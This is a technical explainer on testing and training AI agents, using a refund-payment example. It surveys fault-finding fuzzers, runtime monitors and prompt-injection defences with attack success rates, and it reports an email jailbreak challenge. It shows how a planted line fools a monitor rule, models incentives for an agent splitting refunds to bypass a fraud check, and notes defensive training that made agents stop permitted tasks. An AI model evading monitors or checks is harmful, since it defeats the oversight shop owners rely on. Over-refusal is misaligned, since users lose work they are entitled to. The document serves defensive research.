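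The method has three steps. The first is to search for a run that ends in a fail state. The run starts from a random initial state and follows the policy, but the fuzzer chooses the outcome of each action. The fuzzer uses the numbers that describe the state to estimate how far each outcome is from a fail state. If the fail condition is "the truck's position is past 10", a truck at position 7 is at distance 3. The greedy version always picks the nearest outcome and looks further ahead when several are equally near. Another version picks an outcome at distance h with a probability proportional to e⁻ʰ, so with two outcomes at distances 1 and 4, it picks the nearer one 95% of the time.

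The second step checks whether each state on the harmful run had a policy that would have avoided all fail states. The third step works backwards along the run to find the decision that led out of the safe region. The program keeps its earlier results to avoid re-examining the same states.

In the refund model with the payment queue, a harmful run goes from *owed* to *two queued* to *paid twice*. *Owed* is a bug because the agent could have used duplicate protection there, and the fault is submitting without it. *Two queued* is not a bug, even though the money goes out from that state, because nobody can withdraw the queued requests.

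The same model shows how a distance estimate can mislead the fuzzer. If the estimate counts only completed payments, *paid once* looks closer to *paid twice* than *two queued* does. The greedy fuzzer then always chooses *paid once* and never finds the double payment, which a fuzzer choosing outcomes uniformly at random would find quickly. Counting queued requests as well fixes this, but someone has to know to include them.

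Jain and colleagues tested the method on 13 benchmark domains, including block stacking, sliding puzzles, a truck that must not drive off the end of a line, and control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. The policies were small neural networks, and for the new benchmarks the researchers chose the best-performing unsafe network. They ran each version of the fuzzer 1,000 times on each problem.

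In the four control tasks, actions have only one outcome, so all versions behaved identically. No version found a harmful run in the two block-stacking domains. In the other seven, the biased versions found "many more" harmful runs than uniform sampling, according to the paper, which shows the counts only in a chart. The versions with unlimited lookahead found the most harmful runs but took by far the longest.

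The analysis identified at least one fault in 86% of the harmful runs, and almost always exactly one. Someone correcting the policy can then look at a single decision instead of a whole run.

A tester can't calculate the failure rate directly from these counts, because the fuzzer made bad outcomes more common than they really are. If the true probabilities are known, the standard correction is to weight each outcome by its true probability divided by its simulated probability. Suppose the simulated tool pays twice in half of all submissions, when the true rate is one in a thousand. Each double payment then counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure. In 1,000 submissions, about 500 double payments would add up to one failure, which gives the correct rate of 0.001. This correction doesn't work for the greedy fuzzer, because that fuzzer never tries most of the outcomes.

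A search that finds no faults doesn't prove that a policy is safe either. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues point out in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* that fuzzing and fault analysis may miss faults because both have limited time and memory. Even a policy with no faults can be unsafe if a run starts in a state where harm is already unavoidable. Only full verification can establish whether the policy is safe, and in their experiments it often ran out of time.

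The definition of a fault also assumes the worst-case reading. Policy B contains a fault, yet it meets a risk limit of 1%. Cascioli and colleagues suggest that under a risk limit, a fault would be a decision after which the agent can no longer meet the limit. They leave finding such faults to future work.

Language-model agents are harder to search than these benchmarks because the state includes the whole conversation and nobody has a complete model of what can happen next. A tester can still control the simulated tools and users. *Inverting the Shield* describes POLARIS, a system that translates written rules into logical formulas and connects them in a graph. Paths through the graph represent ways to break the rules, alone or in combination, and POLARIS explores them to produce test cases. It covers only written rules, just as a planner considers only the outcomes it has been given.

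### Deciding quickly whether harm was avoidable

The second and third steps of the Saarland method repeatedly check whether a given state is safe. The backward computation of the safe region determines this for every state at once, which is far more than the tester needs. Jain and colleagues designed TarjanSafe to prove quickly that a single state is safe. Starting from that state, it tries to build a safe policy by choosing an action and examining every possible outcome in the same way. If an outcome turns out to be unsafe, it tries another action. It can stop as soon as all outcomes lead back to states it is already examining, because the agent can then loop forever without entering a fail state.

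This usually takes a fraction of a second, since harmless loops are often easy to find. But Schmalz and Jain show that TarjanSafe can take exponential time, because it records a state as safe only after examining the whole loop containing that state. Until then, it may re-examine the state each time it reaches it by another route.

Their example is a series of two-state layers. Each state can lead to either state in the next layer, and the last layer leads back to the start. There are no fail states, so every policy is safe, but TarjanSafe still has to follow every route from the first layer to the last before it finishes. With d layers there are 2d + 2 states but 2ᵈ routes, so 30 layers give 62 states and more than a billion routes.

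Schmalz and Jain's alternative, iPI, examines each state at most once per pass. It provisionally accepts a state if some action has no known unsafe outcome, and otherwise marks the state as unsafe. Because it may accept a state before finding that one of its successors is unsafe, it repeats the process until a pass finds no unsafe state or marks the starting state as unsafe.

Every inconclusive pass of iPI marks at least one new state as unsafe, so with n states it makes at most n passes. The running time is at most proportional to b × m × n, where m is the number of actions and b is the largest number of outcomes an action can have. In the best case, iPI finds a safe policy on the first pass, as TarjanSafe does.

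TarjanSafe and iPI performed about equally well on larger versions of the Saarland benchmarks, where iPI settled almost every case within a second. Schmalz and Jain also tested a version of the game *Flappy Bird*, in which the bird moves up or down, may drift to the right, and reappears on the left after crossing the screen. For safe states, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially faster than iPI's. For unsafe states, there was no significant difference, because the search could stop before it had tried every route.

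Like the bird flying its endless circuit, an agent that handles refunds finishes one and then waits for the next customer. A model of such an agent could have many routes back to the start, so iPI is probably the better choice.

### Checking that the agent can't get stuck

A designer who assumes fairness has to check that the policy can still reach the goal from every state the agent can enter. With a model, this takes two searches of the policy's graph. The first works forwards from the initial states to find every state the agent can enter. The second works backwards from the goal to find every state from which the policy can reach it. If the first search finds a state that the second does not, the policy is not strong-cyclic. Policy B fails this check because the agent can enter *paid twice* and cannot reach the goal from there.

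Each search processes every transition at most once, so the check is fast if the graph is small enough to build. The check needs no probabilities, and it finds dead ends that a random test would rarely reach. Ten thousand successful refunds are little evidence of what the agent does after a type of failure that didn't occur in any of them.

A tester can approximate the check for a language-model agent by making a tool fail at one step, letting everything work normally afterwards, and seeing whether the agent still completes the task. Repeating this at every step shows where a single failure makes the agent give up or get stuck in a loop. The test should also include long series of failures, because the conversation history is part of the agent's state, and an agent that recovers from one timeout may behave differently after twenty.

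The structural check assumes that a retry has a real chance of working. The shop can test this separately by comparing first and later attempts in its logs, as described earlier, and second attempts may be enough. In the example with closed accounts, about 1,090 of 10,000 first attempts fail, and 82% of second attempts succeed, compared with 89% of first attempts. With 1,090 second attempts, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large.

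The computer-use study suggests that an agent's own retries are not independent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let agents retry up to five times, telling them only that they had failed, and GPT-5's success rate rose from 57.6% to 64.5%. Separate runs would probably have done better. In ten separate runs, the agent solved 78% of tasks at least once. Because the first few runs add the most, six should have solved at least 69%, if the two experiments are comparable.

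When a simulated user explained what was wrong, GPT-5 reached 73.0% and Kimi 2.5 reached 72.7%, compared with 62.3% after a bare failure message. Some failures evidently came from a misunderstanding, which another attempt at the same task doesn't correct. The simulated user could see the benchmark's evaluation results, so real customers may give less useful explanations.

Testers should also include a permanent failure, such as a closed account. No policy can reach the goal in that case, so the agent passes if it stops within its retry limit and reports the problem.

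### Six thousand failed attacks

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address and invited the public to make it reveal a secret file. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about 15 lines of security instructions. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reported 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders within three days. By June there had been 6,000 attempts, and nobody had obtained the secret.

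If these were independent samples, the 3/n rule would put the success rate of such an email below 0.05%. But at a rate of 0.05%, an attacker who sent 2,000 emails would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

But the attempts weren't independent. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began to skip emails because they resembled earlier ones, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. It also wrote in its memory that it was probably taking part in a coordinated security exercise. An agent that receives one malicious email among hundreds of ordinary ones would not have this warning, so attacks on it could succeed more often.

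Most of the attacks were also single emails. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 messages with the agent would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once. The challenge gave attackers little chance to have such an exchange, because replying to everyone would have cost too much. The results for Shade, the adaptive attacker described earlier, show how much a better attack method can matter.

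Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, considers the result a sign that training has made prompt injection much harder. He still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated one would fail. His advice follows from the worst-case reading, under which a guarantee must also cover attacks that the challenge's participants didn't try.

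The challenge also tested only whether the agent kept the secret. An agent that ignored all its email would have passed, so a useful version of the test would include genuine requests and count how many the agent handled.

### What the trace has to record

All these tests depend on recognising a bad run. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a program can do this from recorded tool calls. The records came from runs in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, and STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a series of individually harmless calls leads to a harmful one. Kekatos and colleagues did not run any agents themselves, but fed these records to MonPoly, an existing program that checks event logs against rules in temporal logic.

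They began with five general rules. Each requires an earlier approval for one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or operating a device. For deletions, the rule is

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)),

where □ means "always" and ◆ means "at some earlier point". The rules caught 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. But they also raised an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs, which is far too often for a shield that blocks actions.

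The logic can distinguish an approved payment from an unapproved one, but many of the records used for testing contain no approvals. The user in AgentDojo speaks only once, at the beginning, so no run contains an approval and the rule "no payment without approval" flags every payment. In STAC, only 3 of the 483 records contain an approval before the harmful step. Kekatos and colleagues found an approval in 52.5% of the 1,980 recorded conversations from τ-bench, where the agent has to ask before it changes anything.

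Where the records contained more detail, better rules were possible. In the banking tasks, a transfer to someone who already appears in the account's history is less suspicious than one to a stranger. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Rule for bank transfers | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Alarms that one planted line removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every transfer without an approval | 79.2% | 44.0% | not tested |
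| Flag transfers to payees who do not appear earlier in the record | 70.0% | 24.0% | 94% |
| The same, but count only payees returned by a lookup the agent made | 70.0% | 24.0% | 0% |

The third column is imprecise because it is based on only 25 harmless banking runs. For the last column, Kekatos and colleagues added a line with the attacker's account details to text that the agent had read. The second rule accepted that line as evidence of a known payee. The third rule did not, although an attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still defeat it. The second and third rules gave identical results on the original records, so a test without an attacker would have given no reason to prefer the third.

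None of the collections records when each call happened, so they can't be used to test a rule such as "send data only within 24 hours of the user's consent". Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to show that MonPoly can enforce this rule. They propose recording twelve items for every call, including the time, the source of the information, the approval and the state before and after. The refund shop should also record the idempotency key. Without it, the log of a refund submitted twice looks the same under Policy A and Policy B.

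A monitor that misses failures also weakens the sampling test. If it recognises a share d of the harmful runs, n runs without an alarm only support a failure rate below 3/(d × n). With d = 0.7, supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 4,300 runs instead of 3,000. This correction works only if the monitor is equally likely to recognise every kind of harm. The five rules check types of action, not the wording of messages, so they will miss harm caused by false information in an ordinary reply to a customer, however many runs the shop tests.

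## How the choice changes training

Training an agent also requires an assumption about uncertain outcomes, and the usual method, reinforcement learning, already treats them as random. The agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts its policy towards the actions that earned the most on average, so each outcome counts in proportion to how often it occurs. This method also allows some risk of harm, and the developer sets the limit, often without noticing, by choosing how much reward to deduct for a harmful outcome.

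### The risk limit hidden in a penalty

Suppose the shop's payment tool has no duplicate protection. The agent can follow Policy B and resubmit until the shop has paid, or follow Policy C and hand the case to the clerk. The developer gives a reward of 1 for a correct refund and −L for a double one, and deducts 0.1 for the clerk's delay. Retries cost nothing. Policy B pays correctly in 900 of 901 refunds, so the average rewards are

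B: (900 − L)/901  C: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

B earns more until L exceeds 900 − 0.9 × 901, or about 89. More generally, a policy that pays twice with probability q and otherwise pays correctly earns 1 − (1 + L)q on average. It earns more than the clerk as long as q is below the hidden risk limit of 0.1/(1 + L).

| Penalty L | Average reward of B | Average reward of C | Hidden risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
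| 0 | 0.999 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.988 | 0.9 | 0.91% |
| 50 | 0.943 | 0.9 | 0.20% |
| 100 | 0.888 | 0.9 | 0.099% |

The limit also depends on rewards unrelated to harm. If the clerk's delay reduced the reward by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the agent would switch to the clerk at a penalty of about 8. A developer who adjusts this reduction to make the agent faster therefore also changes how many double payments the agent accepts.

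A large penalty has no effect if the harm never occurs during training. In 1,000 practice refunds under Policy B, there is a 33% chance that no double payment occurs. In that case, the average reward observed for Policy B is 1, even if L is a million.

A worst-case objective scores each policy by its worst run. That score is −L for Policy B and 0.9 for Policy C, so the agent chooses the clerk for any positive L.

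### Limiting the expected cost

Developers can also state the limit directly. In a constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Eitan Altman set out in 1999, the agent earns rewards and separately runs up costs. Training looks for a policy that solves

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d,

where E is the average over runs and d is the budget. If a double payment costs 1 and can happen only once per run, the expected cost is simply the probability of a double payment. With a budget of 0.1%, Policy B is slightly too risky. The best policy sends a random 90.1% of refunds through B and the rest to the clerk, which brings the risk to exactly 0.1%.

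Many algorithms look for such a policy by raising a penalty during training when the average cost is over budget and lowering it when the cost is under budget. In this example the penalty would hover around 89, where B and C earn the same.

When costs can add up within a run, the budget is no longer a risk limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 runs and 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one run in ten has a cost of four times the budget. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint does not bound the cost of every run. Its theorem holds "with high probability" over the randomness of learning, which means that every policy tried during training probably has an acceptable average cost.

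A different formulation requires the agent to stay out of fail states for a whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. Developers can ensure this by assigning a cost of 1 to each step in a fail state and setting the budget to δ, because the expected number of such steps is at least the probability of entering a fail state. However, a policy can meet the probability requirement and still exceed that budget. For example, a policy that enters a fail state in 1% of runs and stays there for ten steps has an expected cost of 0.1, ten times its risk. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats the two formulations as related but not equivalent.

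Tetteh and Fleming also measured how bad the worst runs are. They trained five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25, and found that the worst tenth of runs cost on average between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so a test of average cost would have caught them. The exception was the algorithm CPO on the easiest task, where its average cost was 19 but its worst tenth averaged 139. It earned a return of only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best algorithms.

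Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint, including penalties based on the worst runs. On the navigation tasks, the return collapsed before the worst runs came within budget. On two simulated running tasks with a speed limit, several methods, including simply training with a lower budget, brought the worst runs within budget without losing much return. They attribute the difference to runs that are both safe and successful being common in the running tasks and rare in the navigation tasks. If that is right, a shop would gain more from adding duplicate protection than from using a more sophisticated training constraint.

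Enforcing the budget in every run can be too strict. *ProSh* (2025) gives an example in which the best policy with an expected cost of at most 0.5 allows a run with a cost above 0.5. A classical shield would block the action that leads to that run.

### Training for the worst case

Worst-case training looks for the policy π that solves

maximise over π [ min over σ of E[reward of π against σ] ],

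where σ ranges over the opponent's strategies. The opponent can be the one in a robust Markov decision process, which picks the least favourable of the permitted probabilities. With the range used earlier, it makes each submission pay twice with probability 0.005. Policy B then earns (896 − 5L)/901, and the agent switches to the clerk at a penalty of about 17 instead of 89. An opponent who can choose any listed outcome makes it switch at once.

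If developers can't write down the permitted set, they can train a second policy to play the opponent. Researchers began training on adversarial examples with small image classifiers in the 2010s and now do the same with language models. A learned opponent only approximates the minimum in the formula, because it may miss the worst attack. It can also be too strong. If it can make every submission fail and there is no clerk, every policy that never pays twice earns nothing, so the agent can't learn which of them is better.

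### Rewards from temporal logic

A third approach starts from a formula such as "never pay twice and eventually pay". A program translates the formula into an automaton that tracks progress, and the agent gets a reward when the automaton reaches an accepting state. The developer doesn't have to invent a penalty, but these goals are hard to learn from samples.

Suppose one payment tool works once in a million attempts and another never works. After 1,000 attempts, the two will almost certainly look the same, but an agent that keeps trying will eventually pay with the first tool and never with the second. Whatever limit the developer sets on attempts, a tool could work so rarely that more would be needed to distinguish it from a broken one. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) traces the general result to two papers from 2022. For goals in temporal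 logic, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high confidence after a finite number of samples without some prior information about the probabilities. The smallest nonzero probability is enough information to make this guarantee possible. If the developer knew that a working tool succeeds at least once in a hundred attempts, 459 failures in a row would rule out a working tool with 99% confidence.

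Fairness is less convenient for learning than for planning. A planner needs only the list of possible outcomes to check that the agent can still reach the goal after any of them, but a learner has to discover that list from samples, which may not include rare outcomes.

Standard algorithms add a second problem because they discount later rewards. If γ is the discount factor, reaching the goal at step k earns γᵏ. Suppose one route reaches the goal at the first step with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a dead end, while another always gets there in 20 steps. With γ = 0.99, the risky route earns 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 on average and the certain one earns 0.99²⁰ = 0.818, so the agent chooses the risky route. Raising γ to 0.995 reverses the choice, but for any γ below 1, the agent will still prefer the risky route if the certain one is long enough. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a proof that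 no translation into discounted rewards preserves even near-optimal policies.

Their own algorithm works in stages. At stage k, it uses 1/2ᵏ as a guess for the smallest probability, runs enough simulations for that guess, and computes a policy. With probability one, every policy after some stage is optimal. But the algorithm doesn't identify that stage, so the developer can't tell when to stop.

Practical methods avoid the difficulty by narrowing the goal or assuming better access to the environment. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that many of them use restricted versions of temporal logic for finite runs. For the shop, this could mean learning "pay within three attempts" instead of "pay eventually". *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) proves near-optimal sample guarantees for goals that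 the agent must reach repeatedly. The proof assumes a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state. A shop can build such a simulator for its own refund process, but not for its customers.

### Training against fixed attacks

Most work on training language-model agents against an opponent concerns prompt injection. The simplest method is to collect known injections and reward the agent for ignoring them. This still optimises the average reward over the collected attacks.

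He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven existing defences and their own, RETA, on AgentDojo. These are the average results for the small model Qwen3-4B with some of the defences:

| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Tasks completed under adaptive attack | Tasks completed without attack |
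|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| PIGuard, which filters tool results | 3.3% | 33.8% | 65.4% | 63.9% |
| MELON, which compares a second run | 3.9% | 20.8% | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model | 3.5% | 12.5% | 69.2% | 64.9% |
| RETA, which trains the model | 2.9% | 2.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |

The averages don't show how often the strongest attacks succeed. The best adaptive attack succeeded up to 50% of the time against the three existing defences in the table. The comparison with fixed attacks is rough, since the adaptive attacks covered only 40 cases, which the researchers chose because the undefended model was vulnerable in them.

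Adding more attacks to the training data doesn't help if they are all alike. In a pilot experiment, an attacking model generated new injections, but most followed two templates. Training on them raised the success rate of one family of attacks not seen in training from 25.7% to 30.7%. RETA therefore gives its attacking model an extra reward for strategies that differ from those in earlier attacks. The defender also has to explain how each tool call follows from the user's request. Against the strongest adaptive attack, a defender trained only on fixed attacks failed 50% of the time. Training on varied attacks reduced this to 17.5%, and adding the explanations reduced it to 7.5%.

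Rewording attacks can weaken a defence trained on fixed attacks. In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the harmful step looked like part of the normal work and came several steps later. They kept the attacker's goal and the position of the text the same. The attacks' success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 6.2% to 20.8%.

Defensive training can also keep an agent from using information it needs. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a password change that requires a verification code. The original model fetched the code with its tools and finished the task. After defensive training, the model stopped and asked the user for the code, although it had instructions to complete the task alone. The training had penalized it for following instructions in tool results and included few examples in which following them was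 right.

RAISED uses the original model as its own teacher. The model solves tasks it has generated, and RAISED records the probabilities it gave to each next token. A copy then learns to produce the same probabilities when the tool results also contain an injection. On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate on the model Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the completion rate without attacks fell from 84.5% to 83.5%. SecAlign++, an earlier training method, achieved about the same protection but completed 77.3% of tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark where tool results also contain instructions that the agent should follow, RAISED completed 60.0% of tasks and SecAlign++ completed 45.6%.

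Dhouib and colleagues limit these claims to fixed attacks. They tried an adaptive attack, but in most settings its optimiser never found a successful injection to learn from. They note that a failed optimisation is not evidence of robustness, and they leave these runs out of their results. The copy also repeats the original model's mistakes, so an agent that already submits refunds twice would keep doing so.

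### Training against an attacker that learns

RETA trains its attacker against a frozen model, never against the trained defender. In co-evolution, the attacker and defender train together, so the attacker keeps searching for weaknesses in the latest defender.

In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this with the model Qwen3.5-9B. The attacker can place several injections in one task and revise each after seeing how the agent responded to the last. Each side also trains against earlier versions of the other, so that the defender doesn't forget old attacks. Finally, the trained attackers attack two stronger models, and the defender learns from the runs in which those models completed the task safely.

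The rate of successful adaptive attacks fell from 41.3% to 0.2%, and the share of tasks completed safely under attack rose from 39.6% to 76.2%. Without attacks, the agent completed 77.9% of tasks before training and 80.5% after, a difference small enough to be chance. But on travel tasks with standard injections, safe completion fell by 15 percentage points in the final step, with no gain in security.

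Co-evolution by itself reduced the success rate only to 25.8%, and the lessons from the stronger models did the rest. A controlled comparison shows that both steps mattered:

| Starting point | Lessons from fixed attacks | Lessons from trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Model after co-evolution | 9.0% | 0.25% |

The low figure also depends on who attacks. When four of the trained attackers had two attempts each, the share of cases in which at least one succeeded rose from 0.25% to 5.0%. On a separate benchmark with GPT-5.4 as the attacker, attacks succeeded 15.8% of the time before the final lessons and 14.1% after them. Those lessons therefore improved the defender's security much more against familiar attackers than against this new one.

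The rewards in CoER imply a risk limit. The defender earns 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for failing without obeying the injection, and −1 for obeying it. Suppose it can either give up, earning −0.2, or continue, in which case it obeys an injection with probability q and otherwise succeeds. Continuing has an expected reward of 1 − 2q, which is higher than −0.2 as long as q is below 60%. The trained agent is much safer than this limit implies, because it can usually ignore the injection and still finish the task. But when it can't tell an injection from useful guidance, the rewards favour continuing at any risk below 60%.

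An attacker receives almost no reward for an injection that only makes the agent abandon the task, so training searches for the worst case for avoidance but not for goal-reaching.

CoDeL uses a harsher penalty, scoring −8 for obeying an injection and +2 for refusing it, and scores progress on the task separately. But the algorithm divides each kind of score by its spread among the sampled responses. If every response to a prompt either refuses or obeys, scores of +2 and −8 have the same effect as +1 and −1, so the risk limit can't be inferred from the penalty. Yang and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell from 36.4% before training to 4.2% after, and that the agent completed 77.9% of tasks that had no attacks.

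OpenAI has used a similar method on its production models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model trained with about as much computing power as the company used for reinforcement learning on its recent models. When the attacker trained against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders gave it an incentive to look for the particular weaknesses of each.

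OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test set, when tested on scenarios and classes of attack that OpenAI had kept out of training. In a repeat of the public competition described earlier, with GPT-Red as the attacker, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. Wallace and colleagues still consider robustness "far from solved".

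### Repairing a policy after testing

Testing can locate the decision that made harm possible, and the developer may want to correct it without retraining the whole policy. Cascioli and colleagues do this for policies made of decision trees. Each tree gives every action a score based on the state, and the policy takes the action with the highest total.

For each fault, their program requires the total score of the faulty action to fall below that of some other action in that state. It then finds the smallest change to the scores that meets all these requirements. If the trees can't distinguish two states that need different corrections, it adds a tree that can. The program then searches the corrected policy for new faults and repeats the process, keeping the earlier corrections. If the set of states is finite and a safe policy exists from every starting state, this always produces a safe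 policy, given unlimited time.

The table gives some of the results. "Unsafe starts" are starting states from which the policy can reach a fail state. The comparison method corrects only the exact states where it found faults.

| Task | Faults found | Unsafe starts before | Unsafe starts after | Goal reached before | Goal reached after | Unsafe starts with exact-state corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
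| Truck on a one-way line, larger version | 11,349 | 100% | 1.2% | 0% | 98.8% | 95.3% |
| Aircraft-parts logistics, four jigs (frames that carry the parts) | 203 | 100% | 0% | 85.0% | 100% | 79.1% |
| Eight blocks, first version | 1 | 1.1% | 0% | 92.0% | 77.7% | 0% |
| Eight blocks, second version | 15 | 1.3% | 0% | 91.8% | 37.3% | 0.9% |

In the first two tasks, the corrections carried over to many states that the search had never visited. In six cases, including the logistics task, a verification program could then prove the policy safe.

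The block-stacking tasks show that a correction can do harm when it spreads to other states. In the first version, correcting a single fault removed all the unsafe starts but made the policy loop, so it reached the goal less often. Changing the policy only in the faulty state also removed the unsafe starts, and the policy still reached the goal 92.8% of the time. After a repair, the shop should therefore check again that the agent can reach the goal from every state it can enter.

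The method also applies the worst-case interpretation to every fault, so it would correct Policy B even if the shop had accepted a 1% risk. Language models are harder to repair this way because changing any weight in a neural network may affect any decision, while changing a tree's score affects only the states that use it.

### Learning when to stop

Training can teach an agent to retry too often. Suppose the agent gains 1 for paying the customer and loses 0.01 for each submission. As in the earlier example, one customer in a hundred has closed their account, and submissions to open accounts fail with probability 0.1. After three failures, the account is open with probability 0.09, so another attempt gains 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081 on average, more than the 0.01 it loses. After four, the average gain is only 0.009, so the best policy is to stop.

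If the training simulator contained no closed accounts, another attempt would always gain 0.9, and the best policy would be to keep submitting forever. The fault simulator in the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues works this way because every failure in it clears at random. If submissions carried no penalty, the agent would have no reason to stop even when some accounts were closed.

A deliberate block, such as a rejection by a fraud check, creates a worse incentive. Suppose the agent can get around the check by splitting a refund into two smaller ones, and the training program detects this 10% of the time. If the reward is 1 when the agent isn't caught, −L when it is, and 0 for stopping, then getting around the check has an average reward of 0.9 − 0.1L. When L is below 9, that is better than stopping, so the agent learns to treat a refusal as one more obstacle.

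Direct evidence on either problem is scarce. In some of RAISED's training tasks, a tool suggests another way forward after an action fails. When Dhouib and colleagues stopped steering the task generator towards these and similar situations, the completion rate without attacks fell from 83.5% to 80.8% on AgentDojo and from 60.0% to 56.7% on AgentDyn. Such tasks probably help agents recover from failures, but these rates don't measure whether an agent gives up when it should.

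There is better evidence for the opposite mistake. The password example is one case, and He and colleagues also found that RETA's defender sometimes rejected harmless tool results or stopped before finishing a task. An agent trained to respect every refusal could likewise start giving up after ordinary timeouts.

Training therefore needs examples of temporary failures, permanent failures and deliberate blocks, with a different reward for each. The reward for closed accounts is simple to set, because the simulator records which accounts are closed and can reward the agent for reporting them. For blocks, the reward has to depend on what the agent did after the refusal. The final state of the database isn't enough, because the customer has the money whether the agent obtained approval or bypassed the check.
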